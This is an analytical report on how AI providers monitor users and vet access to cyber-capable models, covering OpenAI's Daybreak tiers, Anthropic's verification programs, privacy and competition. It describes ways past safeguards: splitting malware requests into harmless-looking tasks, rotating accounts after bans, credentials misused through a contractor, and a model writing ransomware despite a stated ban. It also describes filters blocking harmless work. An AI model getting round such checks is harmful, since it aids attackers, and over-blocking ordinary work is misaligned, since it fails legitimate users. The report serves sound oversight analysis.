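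Providers also know less about customers who reach their models through a reseller. A reseller's account may carry requests from many people, and the provider can't easily tell them apart. One such account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of those customers used it to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, evade the immune system. Resellers also split traffic between Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds, so no single company has all the account records.

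Misuse is also harder to detect when it is spread across many accounts. For example, a man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic eventually connected the accounts, but nobody outside the company can know how many other such groups it has missed.

The hardest cases involve requests that are innocent by themselves. A Russian procurement manager asked Claude for price inquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and Anthropic concluded from the whole exchange that he was trying to get around European trade controls. The dating apps' instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion chatbot. The same message may go to a user who believes he is talking to a woman and to one who knows he is talking to software, so the deception doesn't appear in the text.

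Refusals help more when the purpose is obvious. One Iranian group made direct requests for malicious software, and Claude refused nine out of ten. Claude refused less consistently when the group split the work into smaller tasks. Better classifiers can reduce this gap, but Anthropic doubts they can close it in biology. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers worked on toxins that could become either medicines or weapons, and the classifier mostly let them continue. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, and one strict enough to stop these researchers would also have stopped people developing painkillers.

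These limits fit Ansari's assessment of 20 ways to monitor, verify and control the use of AI models. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already has the basic technology in commercial use. But Ansari considers them reliable only when the company serving the model cooperates and the user has no more than moderate capabilities.

### Privacy and how long companies keep records

To monitor users, a provider has to process what they write, and people tell AI models about their health, their employers' secrets and their political views. Ansari points out that inspecting individual requests intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring how a company trains its models, and that the law in this area lags behind the technology.

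Anthropic's September report shows how much investigators can learn. It says that two suspected hackers were undergraduates at a university in Hunan and that one was interviewing for a job at a security company. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude. Those requests contained passwords, internal company documents and surveillance footage of an individual in Chengdu. The customers thought they were using a different company's model, so they could not decide whether to trust Anthropic with their data.

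Governments may also want the records. Anthropic handles legal requests for user data, which can include the content of conversations, and shares some findings with authorities on its own initiative. A dissident may reasonably worry about both, even if the company is trying to catch people who spy on dissidents.

Defenders of monitoring can answer that software does most of the reading and that people see only a small part of the traffic. This reduces the intrusion, but it is little comfort to someone whose innocent conversation a classifier flags. Tools such as Clio help more, because they let an analyst study patterns of use before opening anyone's conversation. But investigators eventually need access to individual conversations to establish what a particular user did.

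A stronger reply is that misuse violates privacy too. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report built a search engine that combined stolen political records with tens of millions of rows of other personal data, including health identifiers. Other users compiled files on Uyghurs, Iranian dissidents and religious leaders. None of the people whose data was collected had agreed to any company's terms, and monitoring was one of the few protections they had. That justifies looking for such operations, but not keeping every user's conversations indefinitely.

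Data retention periods are a compromise between these interests. Google's is 55 days for Gemini developers, and OpenAI set a 30-day default for API data in 2023. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data or delete their accounts.

A short retention period limits what a thief, a curious employee or a government can obtain, but a provider that discovers a misuse campaign late may underestimate the harm and the number of accounts involved. Keeping flagged conversations for longer and deleting the rest on schedule would protect most users, but it would also delete any of the campaign's requests that the classifier missed at the time.

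## How do today's vetted-access programs for AI models work, and how well do they keep others out?

OpenAI stopped reviewing its customers' products in March 2023. It began checking customers again in April 2025, when it introduced a way for organizations that use its API to verify themselves with a government ID from a supported country. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* quotes the company as saying that "a small minority of developers" were deliberately breaking its rules. OpenAI hoped to reduce unsafe use while still offering more advanced capabilities to developers in general.

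The old production review covered what a product would do, whereas the new check only establishes who is behind an account. OpenAI can check far more customers this way because nobody has to read a proposal. The check probably matters most for people who try to return after a ban. At first, each ID could verify one organization every 90 days, so a banned customer with one passport had to use somebody else's ID or wait up to three months.

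Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, told IT Brew that OpenAI's verification check was a "baby step". She said it covered organizations but not the individuals who used their accounts, and that criminals could take over the login of someone who had passed. OpenAI has since added measures against both weaknesses, mostly for customers who do security work.

### Fewer refusals for verified defenders

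On February 5, 2026, OpenAI launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that could work on its own for hours or days. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions meant to stop attackers had also obstructed honest security work. Under the pilot, individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals, and a few organizations received more permissive models.

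OpenAI announced on April 14 that it would expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse less security work and to analyze compiled programs without their source code. Only vetted security companies, organizations and researchers could use it at first. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the expansion as a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who uses them.

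OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives an example of what each level of access allows. If a user without approval asks for a working demonstration of a publicly known flaw in some web software, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a scanner that finds affected versions. If an approved user asks, GPT-5.5 writes the demonstration. If the approved user then asks to try it on a live server, GPT-5.5 refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber runs the attack.

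OpenAI says it continues to block approved users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. The ban on attacking other people's systems is difficult to enforce, because OpenAI can't tell from a server's address whether its owner has agreed to a test. OpenAI writes that expanding access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission.

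### What the Daybreak tiers unlock

On August 10, OpenAI introduced two tiers of access under Daybreak, its line of security products. The table shows how they stood in late November. It is based on OpenAI's help page and, for individual checks, Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

| Access | Who can get it | What OpenAI checks | What it unlocks |
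|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Adults on a paid plan, companies, governments | For individuals, a government ID, other identity records, the state of their device and a hardware security key; for organizations, who they are and what defensive work they plan | Fewer refusals on many general models for work such as analyzing malware, investigating break-ins and testing patches |
| Daybreak Red | Organizations, with a few individual exceptions | The organization's identity, security capabilities and intended use | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on the newest general models, for authorized attacks and exploit research |
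| GPT-6 Cyber | Red customers that OpenAI approves separately | The security of the customer's setup, including a list of permitted network addresses | OpenAI's strongest security model |

After approval, an administrator still has to turn Daybreak on for particular staff or projects, and in the programming app the user also switches it on before making a request. These steps partly address Litan's objection about individual users. Customers may use Daybreak only for internal work, so they can't build it into products for people OpenAI hasn't checked.

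OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a test of how much the tiers differ. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one exploit.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
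| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference to how GPT-5.6 Sol handles these requests. It removes the filters around the model, but OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse such requests. An impostor who got into Blue would therefore gain much less than one who got into Red, so it makes sense for OpenAI to let individuals apply for Blue but only organizations apply for Red. In its August announcement, OpenAI had still offered both tiers to individuals.

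The test measures willingness to help, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Cyber is 63 times as dangerous as the standard model. On another OpenAI test, which involved finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. The 1.5 percent figure is also weak evidence of what a patient attacker could get from the standard model by splitting a project into harmless-looking requests, as the Iranian group that Anthropic banned did with Claude.

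GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability "Critical", the top level on its own scale, up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI planned to extend the model to all Red customers within weeks, but its help page still listed separate approval as a requirement in late November.

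OpenAI has also become stricter about its general models as they have improved. Blue customers get fewer refusals than usual from GPT-6 Sol, but they get the standard refusals from the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI loosens those two models only for Red customers. A defender who passed the check in August may find in November that their access no longer covers the best models.

### Anthropic begins with about fifty organizations

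Anthropic was more selective. On April 7, 2026, a week before OpenAI's expansion, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and Project Glasswing, a plan for sharing the model with a limited group. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the project.

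Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software. Anthropic attributes this to the model's general skill at understanding and changing complex programs. The hacking ability was therefore hard to separate from the coding ability ordinary customers would want, so Anthropic had to restrict the whole model or put filters around it.

Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program for approved security professionals. The program had a single level of access, to models less powerful than Mythos, until October 6, when Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added newer Mythos models to all of them. The table summarizes Anthropic's published rules.

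| Tier | Who can apply | What Anthropic asks for | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organizations on a paid plan | Proof of identity, a description of the work, multi-factor authentication | Malware analysis, responses to break-ins, confirming that flaws are real |
| Red Team Access | Organizations whose teams attack systems with permission, up to 75 users each | Proof of the team's experience or standing, background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic | Authorized attacks and exploit development |
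| Specialized Access | Organizations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, up to 25 users each | Everything asked about security for Red Team Access, stricter control of devices, and an in-depth review with the US government | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques |

In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. If an organization exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all of its users lose access until it is back within the limit. For current models, Glasswing members move to the top tier without a new review.

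Anthropic also judges who might end up using the model after an applicant gets access, which identity documents can't show. It may refuse an organization that local law could force to hand over access, and it says it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria could keep out a security firm in a country that Anthropic distrusts, however good the firm's record.

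To use certain features, ordinary Claude users may also have to provide a physical government ID and a live selfie, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. Persona, which OpenAI uses to verify individuals, handles these checks too. An attacker who learned to fool Persona might therefore get past both providers' identity checks, although either provider could still refuse him for other reasons.

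### Open criteria or a short list

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for giving access to anyone who meets clear, objective criteria and automating as much of the checking as possible. OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". A company that draws up its own list of approved users is likely to start with large firms it already knows. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need access more but would have trouble getting onto the list.

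Attackers can also use published criteria to prepare their applications, and a criminal with a clean record can pass an identity check using their real identity. Larger programs have more accounts to steal. If thieves take over one approved account in 2,000 each year, a program with 1,000 accounts would average one theft every two years, and a program with 10,000 would average five a year.

With fifty partners, a provider can learn about each one, and all of them have reputations to protect. The partners can also repair flaws before other people have a model that finds them. If a flaw is in shared software such as Linux or Firefox, a few maintainers can fix it, and anyone who installs the update benefits. But if a hospital has set up its own network badly, neither Apple nor the Linux Foundation can repair it. The hospital needs its own access to the model, or has to hire someone who has it.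 A short list of partners therefore suits the first weeks after a new model appears, when maintainers of shared software have the most to do, and becomes harder to defend over time.

The head start that vetting gives defenders may be brief. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compared open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks in July 2026. It found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But if they catch up within a year, vetting will have delayed attackers by only months, and its value will depend on how much defenders fixed in that time.

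Anthropic's and OpenAI's access policies have become more alike since April. Anthropic reserved its first Mythos model for about fifty organizations that month, but by October an independent researcher with a passport and a paid plan could apply for a Mythos model. OpenAI meanwhile gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of its choosing. Its criteria for Daybreak now include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity community, which someone at OpenAI has to judge. Google's Fairwind program also gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber restrictions. All three companies seem to have settled on limiting their most dangerous models to a short list of users, and the two with published tiers offer somewhat older or more restricted models to people who meet set conditions.

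### Outsiders use Mythos Preview from its first day

Restricting a model to a short list of users protects it only if those users don't share their access. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it, and had been using it.

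Fortune (2026) reports that the group got in partly because one member worked for an outside contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the contractor does evaluation work for Anthropic and that the group used that member's credentials. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems and had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

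The group used the model regularly for two weeks, though not for cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg's source. The source gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group had access. How the group used the model is less certain, because the only account comes from someone who knew the members and had reason to present them as harmless. Anthropic could check this account if it or the contractor kept records of the group's requests.

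Anthropic's statement mentions only a report of unauthorized access, which suggests that it learned of the group from journalists. If so, its monitoring missed two weeks of use of a model that very few people were supposed to have. Monitoring should be easiest here because a contractor's account has a narrow purpose, and someone chatting through an account meant for evaluations ought to stand out. But a classifier for attempted hacking would not have flagged the group, since it apparently didn't try any.

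Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) points out that the group had the model before CISA, the US government's cyber defense agency. The comparison is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it reflects the order in which Anthropic admitted people more than the quality of its checks on partners. None of the reports suggests that a Glasswing partner lied on an application or that Anthropic approved the wrong company. The group got in through a supplier, so better vetting of customers would not have kept it out.

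The forum's members never had the Mythos files, so Anthropic, unlike Meta after the LLaMA leak, could still cut them off.

### Protecting accounts after approval

Many of the newer rules are meant to stop one person from using another's approval. OpenAI announced that from September 1, 2026, all individual Daybreak accounts would need a hardware security key, a small device that proves its owner is present at login. Existing members had until October 1. The secret that identifies the user never leaves the key, so a criminal can't steal it through a fake login page or from a password file. Members who don't comply lose their special access but keep their ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

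A hardware key works well against a stranger with a stolen password, but it does little to stop an approved user from sharing access. The user can lend the key to a friend, or log in and let the friend use the computer. An intruder who controls the computer may also be able to use the account while its owner is logged in.

Anthropic's rules for Red Team Access come closer to addressing the contractor's case, because they require company-controlled devices and background checks. Under such rules, a login shared in a chat group should not work on a member's home computer. But this depends largely on whether customers follow the rules. Anthropic asks each organization to attest that it has these controls, and a firm can attest to controls that it implements badly. Anthropic enforces other rules itself, such as the expiry of API keys. From December 15, even Defense Access will no longer accept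 such keys, and organizations will have to use short-lived credentials issued by their own systems.

The verification can fail too. In November, OpenAI disclosed a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts it affected. It apologized and told the users to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts were affected, how long the fault lasted, or whether any of the accounts belonged to people who should have failed. While the fault lasted, outsiders who relied on Blue's identity check trusted it more than they should have, though its only practical effect may have been that honest researchers lost some days of work.

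### What one unrestricted user could do

The people who got into Mythos Preview reportedly had no interest in hacking. Someone who wanted to hack could now do a great deal with one of the newest models without its safeguards. On December 1, 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. Zero Energy imitated a company with hardened systems, and its builders hadn't deliberately planted a way in.

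AISI turned off the models' safeguards and let them work unaided. Both models took over the network in every completed run, and both did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat a much smaller, weakly defended AISI network only in April.

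Real attacks would be harder. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so no employee could notice conspicuous activity and lock the models out. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. We therefore can't infer from the result how many real companies such a model could break into. But both GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models faced an undefended network, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, still failed.

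Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar jump on tests that include looking for new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 17 percent. Neither model solved any in the hardest group.

OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra widely as general models with safeguards. These results bear on vetting because customers approved for Daybreak Red get the same models with fewer refusals. Those customers still face some restrictions and monitoring, so an impostor among them would have somewhat less freedom than AISI's testers did.

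If each malicious user can do more harm, vetting is worthwhile even when such users are rarer. In the earlier example, a check paid for itself if one applicant in 1,000 was malicious and each malicious applicant would do $75,000 of harm. If each would do $750,000 of harm, the same check pays for itself when only one applicant in 10,000 is malicious. A fast agent may also finish an attack before an investigator reads the first alert.

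### Three proposals for joining vetting to monitoring

Today's tiers mostly connect an approved customer to a more permissive model. In a 2025 paper on access controls, Wybitul proposes that the provider instead decide whether to release each answer. A classifier would assign the answer to a risk category, such as advanced virology. Each category would have its own requirements, such as a confirmed post at a research institute, and only users whose verified credentials met them would see the answer. A virologist could then get detailed help with viruses but not with breaking into a bank.

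Anthropic already separates access roughly by field, since approval for its cyber program leaves its biology safeguards in place. Wybitul would extend this to many fields, and nobody would need a credential for an ordinary question. He would also build the classifier into the model as small specialized modules, because a separate, weaker program may not be able to interpret what a stronger model has written. Even if that worked, someone would have to define the categories and decide which credentials count for each.

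*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a three-tier scheme for AI models that design proteins and other biological molecules. The scheme borrows from the customer checks at banks. In the first tier, universities and other research institutions vouch for their researchers and take responsibility for vetting them. In the second, software compares each design with known dangerous sequences and tries to predict what the design would do. The third tier monitors researchers' use of the model for behavior that doesn't fit the declared project.

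The scheme relies on all three because screening designs is especially unreliable in biology. A new protein can be dangerous without resembling any known toxin, and nobody can yet predict its function with confidence. Comparing a researcher's requests with the declared project can still help. If a laboratory that studies plant enzymes began to design variants of a human virus, the provider could ask why without first working out whether the designs would function.

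My main doubt is about the first tier. The firms in *Global Shell Games* were also supposed to vet clients on everyone else's behalf, and many didn't bother where nobody enforced the rule. A university would need a reason to vet carefully, such as the risk that all its staff would lose access after careless approvals. The scheme would also have to include scientists without an institution and decide how to handle institutions that are themselves a concern. The applicants whose chikungunya project alarmed Anthropic in May 2026 intended to work at a military institute, which could presumably have vouched for them.

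Restricting access to a biological AI model may protect less if the model's methods are public. In October 2026, AISI published a study of whether AI coding agents can rebuild such models from limited published information. A group refused access could try to make its own version this way, but it would still need data, computing power and the skill to tell whether the copy worked.

The third proposal, *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), recommends "differential access" for cybersecurity, which means arranging access so that defenders gain more from a model than attackers do. A provider would promote wide access to low-risk capabilities and vet users for riskier ones. It would deny access to the most dangerous capabilities by default, but make exceptions for selected defenders because attackers may get something similar later.

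The programs of 2026 closely resemble this plan. Anyone can use the ordinary models to review their own code, Daybreak and Anthropic's verification program control access to riskier work, and Project Glasswing gave critical defenders a head start with Mythos Preview while denying it to nearly everyone else. The paper proposes that providers consider a defender's role and skill as well as the model's abilities. That seems right, because a team that can't fix the flaws a model finds gains little from the model, and the list of flaws may be stolen.

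### Tests that would show whether the checks work

The three proposals remain largely designs, and there is little public evidence on how well the existing programs work. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their rules in detail, but not how many people applied, how many they refused, or how many approved customers they later caught misusing a model. OpenAI's 95 percent figure measures how much Red unlocks, not whether the right people have access to it.

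Researchers could test the checks the way Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested banks. With the provider's permission but without the reviewers' knowledge, they could apply as invented security firms, some with forged certificates and some with real registrations but no real business, and count how many got in. If the firms with forged papers passed as often as genuine ones, the provider would know its reviewers were reading the documents without verifying them.

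A second test could measure how long a provider takes to notice that someone else is using an approved customer's account. The provider could ask some customers to let testers use their accounts from unfamiliar devices for unfamiliar work. If Anthropic had run such a test on the evaluation contractor's account, it might have learned within hours what it apparently learned after two weeks.

The provider could also thoroughly investigate a random sample of approved accounts by calling employers, checking past jobs and comparing requests with applications. If it investigated 300 accounts and found no impostors, it could be about 95 percent confident that impostors held fewer than 1 percent of accounts. In a program with 10,000 members, there could still be almost 100 impostors. OpenAI might accept that result for Daybreak Blue, which gives an impostor little help with advanced attacks. GPT-6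 Cyber has few enough customers that OpenAI could investigate all of them.

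## What does vetting cost legitimate users, and does competition push companies to drop it?

A program such as Daybreak could keep out every impostor and still not be worth running if it drove away the legitimate security teams it is meant to serve. Vetting takes up legitimate applicants' time and requires them to give up some privacy, and some of them can't pass. It also gives providers a commercial reason to drop their checks, since frustrated customers can try a rival.

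### The wait, and the second approval

The earlier formula for the value of vetting counted the cost of reviews and wrongful refusals but left out the wait, which affects every honest applicant, including those who pass. In that example, 99,900 of the 100,000 applicants were honest. If waiting costs each of them $50 in delayed work, the total is about $5 million, as much as the reviews. Vetting is then worthwhile only if the harm per malicious user exceeds about $137,000, up from $75,000. Waiting costs less if applicants can use an ordinary model in the meantime, as they can at OpenAI and Anthropic.

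After a provider approves a scientist's access, the scientist may still need a university's permission to use it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined 15 programs that offer AI models or computing power to academics, and analyzed the ten that met her criteria. Nine stated who could apply, and five admitted only certain types of institution. The public terms covered much less of what happens after a researcher wins access, and six programs didn't state how long access lasts. For eight or nine of the ten, the terms didn't establish that the researcher could use the access as planned without further permission from a university.

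Lavinda ran into this problem herself. A provider had awarded her team a workspace with 25 seats, but the university's policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data. She received an automated ticket but had no answer after 18 days, and the university still hadn't replied when she published the study.

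One case isn't enough to establish how common such delays are, and the provider didn't cause this one. The count of eight or nine programs is also uncertain because it includes programs whose terms were merely unclear. Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements in the application rules but found only three across all ten programs. Her point about measurement is better supported, since seven programs reported nothing about whether people used what they had won. A provider could therefore count her team as served while the students were still waiting.

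Most of these programs give out free credits or seats, so their entry rules limit who gets them as well as keeping out dangerous users. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is closer to vetting for safety. Its approvals last a year, or about half a year for high-risk work, so a three-year research project would need several.

### Blocked work

Users who haven't applied for vetting, or are still waiting for approval, face the same filters as everyone else. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code in April 2026 about new settings in git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code. Anthropic's filter blocked the request and directed him to the Cyber Verification Program. He applied and was approved within a few days, but was told he still wouldn't be able to do things like write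 ransomware. According to Helton, Claude then wrote ransomware for him.

The filter had blocked a harmless question, and approval had unlocked something Anthropic still prohibited. Helton concluded that the verification "wasn't exactly robust". This is one person's experience from six months before Anthropic divided the program into tiers, but it suggests that a check can inconvenience honest people without doing much to stop dishonest ones.

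Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless along with the suspicious ones, so somebody who finds a small gap in the filter is more likely to get something harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. A new classifier in July flagged even more harmless requests during routine coding. When a request is flagged, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

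Vetting can reduce this burden as well as add to it, because approved testers get fewer refusals. Having to apply leaves a tester at a small firm worse off than unrestricted access would, but better off than a strict filter with no exemptions.

### Passports, and who leaves because of them

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some ordinary Claude users for a government ID. The research firm Forrester predicted in *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* that the checks would deter some hackers and make it easier to connect activity to a person. It also expected the checks to frustrate users and drive some of them to providers that don't ask for ID or to models they could run themselves. It questioned whether simple searches needed such a check.

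This was a forecast, and Forrester gave no count of customers who had left. Complaints can't replace that count, because people who complain often stay and people who leave often don't explain why. Anthropic could measure the effect by comparing users it asked for ID with similar users it didn't ask, and checking how many in each group were still active a month later. The effect would hardly show in company-wide totals. If Anthropic asked 2 percent of its users and a tenth of those left, it would lose 0.2 percent of its users, a loss that ordinary growth would offset.

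Some honest people can't pass vetting no matter how much information they provide. Forrester notes that an expired document can fail the check. Anthropic allows further attempts, but retrying doesn't help a refugee whose government won't renew her passport. An independent scholar can't complete a form that requires an institution. Anthropic may also close an account opened from an unsupported country. These people can be shut out even if nobody suspects them of wrongdoing, as happens when banks drop whole groups of customers.

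### Did rivals end the DALL·E waitlist?

DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, is often the first example people think of when they discuss competition undoing a check. OpenAI previewed it in spring 2022 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. On May 18, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) announced that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist. At that rate, OpenAI would have admitted about 19,000 people by late September. DALL·E 2 had more than 1.5 million users by then, and OpenAI abolished the waitlist.

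Two rivals had opened to the public in the meantime. Midjourney began an open beta in mid-July, and in August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download. VentureBeat mentioned both in its report on the end of the waitlist.

OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributes the end of the waitlist to stronger filters against sexual and violent images and new techniques for detecting and stopping misuse. By mid-May, users had made more than three million images. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of those they downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of the flags, or fewer than 15 violations per 100,000 such images. But OpenAI had picked these users because it trusted them, so their record was a poor guide to how a million strangers would behave.

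The timing doesn't prove that rivals pushed OpenAI to widen access. Jang had already written in May that the company hoped to admit people faster as it gained confidence in its safety system. OpenAI's timeline dates the largest expansion, which brought in over a million users, to June, before either rival had opened. VentureBeat dates the announcement of wider access to July, the month Midjourney opened, so even the order of events is uncertain. OpenAI may well have acted both because of competition and because it had more confidence in its safety system. It's equally unclear why it ended the GPT-3 production review six months later.

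Stable Diffusion also weakened the safety case for OpenAI's waitlist. Anyone OpenAI kept waiting could download Stable Diffusion instead, so the wait prevented less harm than it had in May. A company that cared only about preventing harm might also have dropped the waitlist in September. This makes it hard to infer a company's motives from its decision to drop a check.

### Vetting spreads among competitors

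Competition probably doesn't always weaken vetting, since the leading companies added so much of it in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now vet customers who want help with hacking, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

Newer checks, such as Daybreak and Anthropic's cyber program, offer approved customers more than they could otherwise get, whereas a waitlist stops people from buying anything. A security firm will probably prefer a provider with a vetted tier to one that refuses all exploit work, so competition can encourage providers to start vetting. But competition may also weaken the checks, because the same firm will prefer a provider that approves it in two days to one that takes two weeks. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this, since reviewers can become more lenient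 while the published rules stay the same.

Helton suggests a legal motive as well. The law made banks answerable for what criminals did with their accounts, and AI companies may want proof that they checked their users in case a court asks for it. He doesn't know whether fear of lawsuits or concern for safety matters more to Anthropic, and both would lead to much the same program.

Anthropic has also accepted business costs without pressure from rivals. With Fable 5, it began requiring customer data to be retained for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this "carries real costs for us with customers".

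Anthropic went further in November. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, which it found were below the standard that more capable models require. In effect, Anthropic judged that its monitoring wasn't good enough for general release.

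In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks to the start of training for Anthropic's next model, mainly to protect the model's files from theft and make its behavior more reliable. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened that day. This is only weak evidence against the view that any delay is commercially ruinous, because the stock had been trading for less than two weeks, the essay covered much besides the delay, and one morning's share price doesn't show whether customers will later leave for a better model. Anthropic also had its reputation to consider. Nolan describes protests outside its headquarters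 and public criticism from safety researchers who had once been its allies.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but thinks a careful company can start a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. His evidence is his own recruiting experience, and he admits that the method works best for a company in the lead. A leader can also give up six weeks more easily than a company struggling to sell its models.

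### What a gate can do when open models are months behind

Open-weight models limit what vetting can achieve more than a lax competitor does, because no provider controls who uses them. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by only months in AISI's cyber tests, so a provider that restricts its newest model mostly just delays access to similar capabilities.

In June 2026, the US government restricted Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese developer known for open-weight models, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one working exploit in the report. Restricting access to Fable 5 would therefore have done little to protect the software.

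Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the test covers only the flaws in a single report. It doesn't show that any downloadable model matches Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. Still, the method is good. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. One of its four criteria is how much a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow. A provider could apply the same criterion to each ability it restricts to vetted users.

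People who favor vetting think a delay of a few months is worthwhile because defenders can use it to fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and an open-weight model will be able to find them six months later. If defenders with early access fix 150 flaws a month, 100 will remain when attackers get the open-weight model. If they fix 20 a month, 880 will remain. Honest users outside the program wait six months in both cases, so whether their wait is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how fast defenders fix the flaws.

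The opposing view is that vetting mostly burdens honest users. An attacker who fails a check can switch to an open-weight model without anyone's permission. A hospital's security team that fails the same check may be left with neither model, because rules may limit which software it can install.

This objection is persuasive for abilities that open-weight models already have, but weaker for the newest abilities. Several groups that Anthropic banned came back under new identities although they could have downloaded another model, so they evidently thought Claude was worth the extra effort.

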